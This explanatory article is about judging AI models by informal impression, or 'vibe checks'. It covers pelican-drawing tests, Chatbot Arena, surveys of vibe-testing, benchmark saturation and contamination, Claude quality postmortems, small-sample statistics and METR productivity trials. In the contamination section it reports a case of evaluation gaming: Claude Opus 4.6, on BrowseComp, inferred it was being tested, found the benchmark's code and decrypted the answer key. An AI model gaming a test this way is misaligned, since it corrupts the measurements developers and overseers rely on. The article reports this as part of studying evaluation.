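# Vibes-based evaluation: judging AI models by informal impression

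## What a vibe check is and how people carry one out

A vibe check is an informal judgement of an AI model. Someone uses the model, notes how its answers seem, and decides how good it is, without fixed test questions or a scoring rule. On 4 September 2026, for example, the software engineer Simon Willison got access to GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, and gave it the request he gives every major new model: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so the model must work out in text where the wheels, wings and legs go. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) compared the results by eye with drawings from three older OpenAI models and decided that "the Astra pelicans are much better". Even Astra's lowest setting, at about ten cents a drawing, beat everything the older GPT-5.6 Sol drew at any setting. Vibes-based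 evaluation is the wider practice of relying on such checks, one's own or other people's, to decide how good or how safe a model is.

GPT-6 Astra is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including answers and code. Developers usually compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed, usually public sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is one kind of eval, a systematic test with defined cases and criteria. Companies also run A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get a new version of a product with those of users who keep the old one. In a vibe check, by contrast, nobody has to write down beforehand what will count as a good result.

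### Where the term came from

The phrase "vibe-based eval" goes back at least to May 2023, when Jonathan Frankle of the AI company MosaicML used it on the Latent Space podcast. While a model was training, his team kept giving it the same prompts (the text a user gives a model) and watched how the answers changed. One prompt asked for games that a three-year-old and a seven-year-old could play. "The vibe-based eval cannot be underrated," Frankle said, adding that he didn't really believe any of the numerical measures captured what the team cared about. The researcher Nathan Lambert repeated the remark that November in his newsletter, Interconnects. According to its article *The interface era of AI*, many top researchers were by then discussing "vibes-based evals" or keeping secret prompts to try on new models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, liked to ask how many helicopters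 a human can eat in one sitting.

In *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, Willison (2023) complained that building software on language models had turned into "Vibes Based Development". He couldn't determine from any benchmark whether a model felt right for a task, and he needed a few weeks with each model to get an intuition for its strengths. He hoped the field would move beyond vibes in 2024.

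In May 2024, the language-technology researcher Sebastian Ruder wrote in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* that as public benchmarks lost their standing, researchers and practitioners were increasingly relying on intuition to assess a model's "vibe", meaning how interactions with it feel. Two months later, the journalist Benj Edwards suggested the word "vibemarking" in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted. Edwards was referring to Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that combines many people's preferences into a ranking. So almost from the start, the vocabulary covered both one person's private impression and something rather different, a tally of thousands of impressions.

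By 2025, "vibe check" was an ordinary label for a product review. The technology publisher Every runs a series called *Vibe Check* that includes reviews of many new models. How much of all evaluation works this way is unknown. Olshansky's *vibe checks are all you need* puts the share at 99% of what developers do in practice, but that figure is a practitioner's impression.

### Four steps and what each leaves open

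To carry out a vibe check, a person chooses a prompt, runs it, judges the answer, and generalises from that answer to the model. The online tutorial *Vibe Check* jokingly describes the method as taking a deep breath, talking to the model, and getting the vibe.

People can choose any question for a vibe check, because the prompt stands in for some larger ability that they don't have to name. Asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle might test spatial reasoning, coding, or taste. Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, said he picked it because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such drawing existed online for models to have learned from. The second reason is sound for any test, but neither establishes what a good pelican drawing predicts. There is also no rule for how many questions are enough or when to stop asking.

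Even running the prompt involves many choices. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer and then a poor one. Settings also affect the answer. Willison's September grid varied the reasoning effort, which is roughly how much work a model does before it answers. Below the top setting, Astra did not reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the frame. A person who tried only one setting would have missed this difference. Most people who try a model in an app don't record the setting, the version, or the hidden instructions that the app adds to their prompt.

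Someone then has to judge the answer. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, asks what to conclude if two models draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and one puts the feet correctly on the pedals while the other adds spokes to the wheels. With no rule for weighing these details, two careful people can disagree about which drawing is better, and neither is wrong. The judge also usually knows which model produced which answer.

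The last step, and the largest jump, is to judge the whole model from a few answers. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried Grok 3, a model from the company xAI, for what he called "a quick vibe check over ~2 hours". Willison recorded in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3* that Karpathy placed the model around the level of OpenAI's strongest and slightly above two other rivals. That is a fine-grained ranking to draw from two hours of prompts. It may well have been right, since Karpathy knows the field and ran a varied set of tests, but such a check can't establish how far the ranking applies to tasks he didn't try. Goedecke mentions a looser version, in which people report a "big model smell", an intangible sense of quality that comes from using a model for a while.

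A formal eval specifies much that a vibe check leaves out. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) investigated whether AI companies were training their models to draw a pelican on a bicycle. He first looked through the drawings himself and noticed nothing unusual, but he noted that this kind of check is hard to replicate and that everyone will have a different opinion. He then built an eval that combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. He ran each prompt three times on seven models and had another AI model rate all 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations, and after adjusting for how hard each one is to draw, Castillo found little evidence of special training, though his estimates were too imprecise to detect a small boost. The eval also kept some of the looseness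 of a vibe check, because it relied on a single AI judge and Castillo didn't check whether that judge would give the same ratings twice.

### The main forms

The pelican is the best-known example of a stock prompt, a request that someone gives every new model to compare it with earlier ones. Willison can compare a new model's drawing with others going back to the 16 models he tried in October 2024. The prompt's weakness is that it is now famous enough that AI companies could train their models to do well on it. Castillo notes that Willison's pelicans are often among the most upvoted comments when programmers discuss a release on the forum Hacker News, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers*, spotted one in OpenAI's launch video. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that a company that did this would get caught,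 because if a model drew a suspiciously good pelican, he would test it on other creatures and vehicles.

Other people compare two models directly. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) advised readers to put all their questions to both GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a while and form their own opinion. This makes judging easier, since a person only has to say which answer is better, but it doesn't measure how good either model is.

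Extended use on one's own work takes longer but probably reveals more about a model. In June 2026, seven people at Every spent about a week using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for coding, writing, business strategy and data analysis. Every's *Vibe Check* of the model named it the best coding model in the world, though Katie Parrott, a staff writer, found it too slow for drafting. The review also reported a score of 91 out of 100 on the company's in-house coding benchmark, against 63 for the next best model, so a vibe check can include a formal benchmark. That September, writers at Latent Space ran more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) through GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks of their own. Few people have time for such extensive testing. When several companies released models within two days the same month, Willison (2026) warned that it would take a while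 to judge them well, but published his first impressions anyway.

Staff at AI companies do much the same before outsiders see a model. Lambert described how his former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set up its training software so they could chat with each saved version of a model almost at once. He thinks chatting is how researchers notice unexpected abilities. At OpenAI, experienced staff also try models by hand before release, which the company informally calls a vibe check.

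Most people, though, probably encounter vibe checks second-hand, as verdicts online. Addy Osmani, an engineer who writes about AI coding, shared one from Peter Gostev, who called Fable a "wise owl" and GPT-5.6 Sol a "rottweiler" that would not let go of a problem until it was done. This vivid description might help someone choose a model, but it leaves out the prompts, settings and answers behind it.

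### Chatbot Arena, a partial case

Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena, collects impressions on a large scale. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models chosen at random. The visitor then makes a blind comparison, choosing the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the votes produce a ranking by Elo score, the rating system used in chess.

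Each vote counts as a game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the loser had the higher rating. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model with a 100-point lead therefore has about a 64% chance of winning. By March 2024, according to The Peak's *Benchmarks are the latest frontier of AI hype*, the site had more than 477,000 votes and ranked 75 models.

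Ruder called the site the preferred benchmark for "vibe-based" evals, which is about right, because it combines informal judgement with a fixed procedure. Voters choose what to ask and judge the answers by whatever standard they like, so formatting or humour can sway them. The site hides the models' names, pairs the models at random and turns the votes into a ranking by a stated rule, so that no single person's taste decides the outcome. Haldar likewise argues in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* that asking many paid raters for a subjective opinion is a vibe check at scale. Asking many people produces a stable average of their preferences, but it doesn't show whether a particular user wants the same things as the average voter.

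### What people say they do

Researchers have rarely studied the habit of vibe-checking. One exception, *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), draws on a survey and a collection of public examples of what the paper calls vibe-testing. The 51 survey respondents were volunteers from social media platforms such as X and Reddit. Nearly all had a technical background, 47% described themselves as experts in AI or machine learning, and 92% used AI tools daily.

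Of these people, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, and another 14% weren't sure. Most tried tasks from their own work (74%) or compared the outputs of different models (65%). About half improvised their prompts, while 10% had a consistent set and 18% had a "golden prompt" that they always used. Only 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer held up. Asked what mattered most in a response, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity, 41% fit with their own workflow and 33% tone. So respondents saw themselves as judging more by correctness than by tone, although the survey can't show how carefully they checked the facts.

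Among those who answered the question, 86% had at some point found a model noticeably better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. A single such experience was enough for a yes, so this figure doesn't show that respondents reject benchmarks. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how closely their impressions usually matched published scores, half chose 5 or 6. The most common complaint was that benchmarks don't measure how well a model fits a person's workflow (61%), and 27% named trustworthiness or safety.

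For the second part of the study, the researchers gathered 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. They included only those that named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a subjective judgement. They chose two language models by vibe-testing, according to a footnote, then used them to extract the individual tests and checked the results by hand.

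From this material, Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as evaluation through interaction in which people adapt both what they test and how they judge the answer, to catch practical qualities that benchmarks may miss. Their seven "input" dimensions are the type of task, its complexity, its real-world setting, the role or audience the prompt sets up, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, how tight its constraints are, and whether it includes reference material. Of the eleven "output" dimensions, several would appear in any eval, such as correctness, clarity, and reliability from one run to the next. Others are harder to score, including the mental effort an answer demands, its tone, its fit with a person's work, the friction when a model resists instructions, and whether it seems human or robotic. The remaining three are handling of ambiguity, trustworthiness, and how the person sets up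 the comparison.

This definition emphasizes personal fit, whereas the everyday term implies only that nobody fixed the test in advance. The difference matters because a person can adapt a test to their own needs and still write it down and score it. Itzhak and colleagues try this in a later experiment, which rewrites benchmark prompts to suit different kinds of users.

The survey is weak evidence of how common vibe-testing is. The invitation said the study was about vibe-testing, so people who already did it had more reason to answer. The definition on the first page also included judging a model unconsciously while using it, so almost any regular user could say yes. The 40 reports can't show how common the habit is either, because the researchers searched for words such as "feels" and "vibes" and chose reports for variety. The two sources are better evidence of what technically minded enthusiasts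 look for than of what the public looks for, and neither tests whether the judgements were right.

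## Why people rely on impressions when benchmarks exist

People spend hours or weeks forming their own view of a model, though they could look up a benchmark score in a minute. One reason is that users usually want to know whether one current model is better than another for a particular job, and scores often don't settle that. Benchmarks become too easy for leading models, test answers leak into training data, companies have reasons to tune their models for high scores, and the same model can score very differently under different test conditions.

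### Four weaknesses of benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, reached that point in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch's post *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

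A saturated score can also hide large differences between models. The ARC Prize foundation runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. Its *Results* page lists five recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on the oldest test, ARC-AGI-1, with Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, two points behind. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%, while four of the five leading models have listed scores, all above 97%.

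Old tests stay in use anyway. A speaker at the developer conference AI Engineer cited a blog post in which OpenAI wrote that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, no longer measures the coding ability of the best models. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but that can start out too hard to be informative. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four 0%, so the test can't yet rank those four.

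A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, which allows the model to reproduce a solution instead of working it out. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test with flaws from June to August 2026. Other organisations keep their questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports the best scores only on hidden sets of tasks.

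Models that can search the web create a related problem, because they may find the answers during the test. Steve (2026) describes an example in *Eval Theatre*, a post on a product management blog. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. On two questions, after ordinary searches failed, the model inferred that it was probably being tested on a benchmark, found the benchmark's code and decrypted the answer key.

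Companies also have an incentive to optimise for published scores, since high scores are good publicity. They can train on similar tasks or choose favourable test conditions, and outsiders can rarely check. FrontierMath allows a partial check. OpenAI funded it and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. If OpenAI had trained for the problems it could see, its models should do better on those. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the held-back ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about one benchmark, but most readers of a launch announcement have no held-back problems to compare.

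People who consult benchmarks may not even have stable numbers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%. Some changes may have been honest corrections, but people who read the post at different times saw different comparisons.

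The fourth weakness is that scores depend on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. A program called a harness passes information between the model and the environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. An adapted harness for OpenAI's models also preserves their reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 with the adapted one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement led with the higher score.

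In November 2026 the setup even affected which model came first. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 just behind, at 97.72%. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). The standard setup is the same for every developer's model, but an adapted one may be closer to what customers get. A user who tries both models in the product they would buy doesn't have to decide which setup is fairer.

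Even so, benchmarks have an advantage over impressions because they use problems chosen in advance and count every failure. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing partly on the mathematician Terence Tao, list what is wrong with judging AI by its announced successes in mathematics. People announce successes and not failures, they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, and nobody knows how much a skilled user helped. Most vibe checks that people post online have the same faults.

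### What a score can leave out

Benchmarks mostly score correctness, but two correct answers can differ greatly in tone, length and how much they explain. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure these differences. It defines a "vibe" as any dimension on which people can see that two texts differ, such as formal versus friendly. In its system, one AI model proposes dimensions from sample answers by the two models being compared. Two other AI models then judge which answer ranks higher on each dimension, and the system discards any dimension on which the judges rarely agree or the compared models hardly differ.

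On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the method found Meta's Llama-3-70b funnier than GPT-4 and more willing to give controversial answers. The dimensions identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer people preferred only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So models have recognisable styles, and these explain a modest part of what people like. In a separate test on answers from people and from GPT-3.5, the method recovered most of the differences that human readers had described, but it missed one of the most important, that GPT may make up facts.

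The best model may also differ from one user to the next. After their survey, Itzhak and colleagues tested this with a coding experiment. They took 100 problems from each of two benchmarks and invented four users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. The three types of prompt for each problem were the original wording, a version rewritten for the user, and a neutral paraphrase that added nothing about the user. The paraphrases were a control to show whether any change of wording would have the same effect.

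The researchers compared four pairs of models: GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download; GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o; Google's Gemini 3 Pro with its much smaller Gemma 3 4B; and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. If only one model's code passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise, AI judges took the invented user's point of view and compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and tone. The researchers weighted those judgements by what that user cared about. The table shows the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B on MBPP+, one of the benchmarks.

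| Invented user | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every comparison to winning about three quarters of them. The likely reason is its default style. In the answers the researchers read, GPT-5.1 often gave a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor. The original prompts didn't mention that a beginner was asking, so they gave GPT-5.1 no cue to explain more. The advanced developer already preferred GPT-5.1, and personalised prompts narrowed its lead. The effect varied between pairs of models. Against GPT-4o, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 0.09 to 0.94, but for the two Qwen models the win rate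 stayed at 0.54.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the AI judges. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons, and on the original prompts they agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time. Only eight of the 32 used personalised prompts. Agreement on those was low and the result inconclusive, so the shift may partly reflect the AI judges' preferences. No real person carried out a vibe check in the main experiment. The experiment is good evidence that the best model depends on who is asking and how, but it doesn't show whether people's own informal tests find the right model for them.

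### Two declines that users noticed first

Anthropic has twice confirmed, after weeks of complaints, that its products had become worse in ways its own evals had missed. In August and early September 2025, users reported that its Claude models were giving poorer answers. Three faults in the systems that run the models caused the problem. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Sam McAllister's account for the company, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), said that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software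 with Claude, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

*Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Anthropic explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that makes a mistake and recovers can still pass a test, but a person watching it work sees the mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and more testing on the live service.

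Six months later, users began to complain about Claude Code again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced the problem to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its evals had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The evals had detected this loss, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind it.

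The 26 March change was meant to save users money by deleting Claude's older reasoning once, when they returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working, but increasingly without any record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic staff using the product themselves all missed the bug. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April.

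On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline on its evals. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

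Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The staff were expert users who tried the product constantly, but they missed the problems partly because they were not using quite the same product as the public. An internal experiment made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

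Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, put the general complaint about Claude Code in a form people could check. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes a widely shared analysis under her name of 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls (steps where the model reads a file or runs a command). She found that Claude had moved from reading files before acting to editing first, and concluded that nobody could trust it with complex engineering. Counting what Claude did across thousands of sessions is much better evidence than saying it feels worse, though it doesn't by itself identify the cause. Willison (2026) noted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were grounded in real problems but the models were not at fault.

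Anthropic credited the users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that it could reproduce. The two incidents show that a drop in quality too small or scattered for a set of evals to detect can still be obvious to people who use a product all day. They can't show how often widespread complaints like these are right, since a company has little reason to write a postmortem when it finds nothing wrong.

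### The dispute among product builders

People who build products on language models disagree about how much formal testing they need. Olshansky argues that a vibe check is good enough for most daily work. He tried Llama 3 with his usual instructions and decided, without a formal test, that he still preferred GPT-4. He notes that the habit is older than chatbots. At Twitter in 2014, his team chose words for its spam filter by a "that's not nice test", and at the self-driving car company Waymo in 2020, his team used a "that looks safe test" to build a reference dataset for judging risky situations. The Waymo example also supports evals, because the team recorded its informal judgements and used them as the standard for later tests. Olshansky accepts that formal measures are essential for publishing results and for catching new faults at scale.

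The argument intensified in autumn 2025, when people claimed that Claude Code and other successful coding agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) had no evals at all. The podcaster Aakash Gupta said the claim was affecting the jobs of product managers who had been urging their companies to adopt evals. Chaves, in *Are evals dead?*, gives several reasons why coding might be a special case. AI companies can train models heavily on code because a computer can check whether it works. Developers watch the agent, correct its mistakes and complain loudly, and those mistakes usually do little harm. Chaves works for LangWatch, which sells testing tools, but his reasons also explain why a team with many users, and whose product's mistakes do little harm, might do well without many evals.

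Shreya Shankar, who teaches a popular course on evals with Hamel Husain, replied that such teams do evaluate, though they may do it informally or inherit the testing that AI companies have already done on the underlying models. In the excerpt that Ben's Bites published, she says experts who regularly use their own product and improve it by feel are doing evals. That wouldn't qualify if an eval must have defined cases and criteria, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. Still, a team that relies on feel can't rerun last month's judgement on this month's version. By April 2026, at least, Anthropic was using both evals and staff experience to test Claude Code.

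Others put more weight on testing after release. Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* argues that an eval set tends to become a list of faults the team already knows about, while real users keep finding new ones. The company recommends around 100 test cases to catch known faults, followed by monitoring and A/B tests with real users. Raindrop sells monitoring, but it also says it couldn't safely change its own product without evals. Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, writing for O'Reilly, want both evals and monitoring. They warn that a company can't judge from benchmark scores whether a model suits its product, and that a support bot that succeeds 95% of the time still fails 250 times a day if it handles 5,000 conversations.

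By August 2026, the complaint had changed. Steve wrote that most serious AI products now had evals, but that many teams couldn't interpret them and had never based a decision on them. A score might rise from 0.71 to 0.74 without anyone knowing what either number meant. He suggested two tests: putting a known fault back into the product to see whether the score falls, and asking the team to name a decision that an eval changed. By the second test, Anthropic's 3% drop was a useful result, since the company withdrew the instruction at once.

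Steve thinks too many teams have copied their habits from people who build coding agents and also use them. Doctors, by contrast, don't try out a clinical tool between patients. His best example of a useful eval came from Teresa Torres, who knew her subject well. She had built an AI coach for people who interview customers, and it kept suggesting questions that were too general. She noticed that the bad questions nearly always contained words such as "usually" or "typically". A short script that searched for those words caught almost everything a human reviewer did.

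## How an impression goes wrong

Users were right about both declines in Claude, but people can feel just as sure of a wrong impression. Andrej Karpathy came to doubt vibe checks soon after he ranked Grok 3 on the basis of two hours of prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* reproduces a post in which Karpathy said he had turned to them for lack of good evals and now feared they were misleading. He blamed small samples and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits what one already believes. A tool can also feel more useful than it is, polished wording can hide a false answer, and an answer may be beyond the expertise of the person judging it.

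### Too few trials

Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of the tasks a person might give it, and model B on 70%. The difference matters in practice, because B fails one and a half times as often as A. Yet someone who tries five tasks on each model, and judges every answer perfectly, will find A ahead only about 50% of the time. The two will tie 27% of the time, and B will be ahead 23% of the time.

These figures come from the binomial formula. If a model succeeds on each task with probability p, its chance of exactly k successes in n tasks is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. A gets all five right 33% of the time and B 17% of the time. The chance that A comes out ahead is the sum, over A's possible scores, of the chance that A gets that score times the chance that B scores lower.

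More tasks help, but slowly. After 50 tasks each, B is still ahead about 10% of the time. Researchers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with only a 5% risk of declaring one between two equal models. The number of tasks this takes for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce that number, since an easy or impossible task then affects both scores alike. In the best case, where B never succeeds on a task that A fails, about 80 shared tasks are enough.

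Large differences between models show up quickly, which is the best defence of a quick check. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will beat one that succeeds 30% of the time in 97% of five-task tests. But gaps between successive models are often much smaller. Mowshowitz quotes the podcaster Nathan Labenz, who recalled that the original GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in only about 70% of comparisons. At that rate, a person who compared five pairs of answers would prefer GPT-3.5 overall 16% of the time. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison quotes Karpathy's memory of a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. They found some, but few were clear-cut.

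Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen test. Someone who asks a model 290 times to draw a pelican on a bicycle will learn precisely how well it draws that, but not necessarily how well it does other tasks.

### Expectation

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Karpathy thought everything about it was roughly 20% better than GPT-4, though he couldn't point to one big improvement. He posted both models' answers to five humorous prompts and asked his followers on X to vote blind. They preferred GPT-4 on four of the five. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote on the first three prompts as 56%, 43% and 35%. Karpathy, who knew which model wrote each answer, preferred GPT-4.5 every time, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

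Defenders of GPT-4.5 replied that the voters had judged badly. The forecaster Peter Wildeford remarked that ranking models by writing quality requires people to recognise good writing, and that many can't. He may be right, since a majority vote doesn't settle which joke is funnier. But Mowshowitz, who thinks GPT-4.5 has excellent taste, agreed with the public on all but one prompt. On the three prompts where he preferred GPT-4's answer, he thought both answers were bad. He also warned that "taste" can become circular if it just means whatever people with taste prefer.

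Five jokes are too few to show that GPT-4.5 was the worse writer, and OpenAI's testers preferred it to GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, on 63% of professional queries. The poll is better evidence about Karpathy's impression, because he saw an improvement in all five pairs that most people who didn't know the labels did not see. He may have better taste, or he may have seen what he expected to see. To find out, someone would have to test him blind on many more pairs.

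Expectations can also count against a new model. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and within hours users were complaining that it was cold and robotic. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o as an option a day after retiring it. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models' answers blind. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the users who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. They were self-selected, so the result is weak evidence about users in general.

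The test also left out much of what people were complaining about. The developer told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because otherwise it would have been too easy to tell them apart. One Reddit user had complained that GPT-5 replied with a single sentence where the older model would have written a warm paragraph. A person could prefer GPT-5's short answers in a blind test and still be right that they enjoyed talking to GPT-4o more.

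Hiding a model's name stops it from influencing judges, but their standards can still change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena to study rising standards. Many models on the site are fixed versions that people judge blind over many months. If the verdicts on one of them become harsher, the model can't be the cause. Standards may have risen, but its rivals may also have improved, or different people may be voting.

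### Felt benefit and measured benefit

People also misjudge how much a model helps them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial from early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The AI tools it tested are now far out of date, so it is mainly useful today as evidence about self-assessment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

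Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but a 20% saving is well outside that range. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The same developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They misjudged the difference AI made, perhaps because nobody does the same task both ways and compares the times. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking output. Some said the work took less effort, which is easy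 to mistake for taking less time.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings, since these developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the keenest AI users wouldn't take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. By early 2026, developers who felt faster with AI probably were faster.

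People may still exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents put the gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

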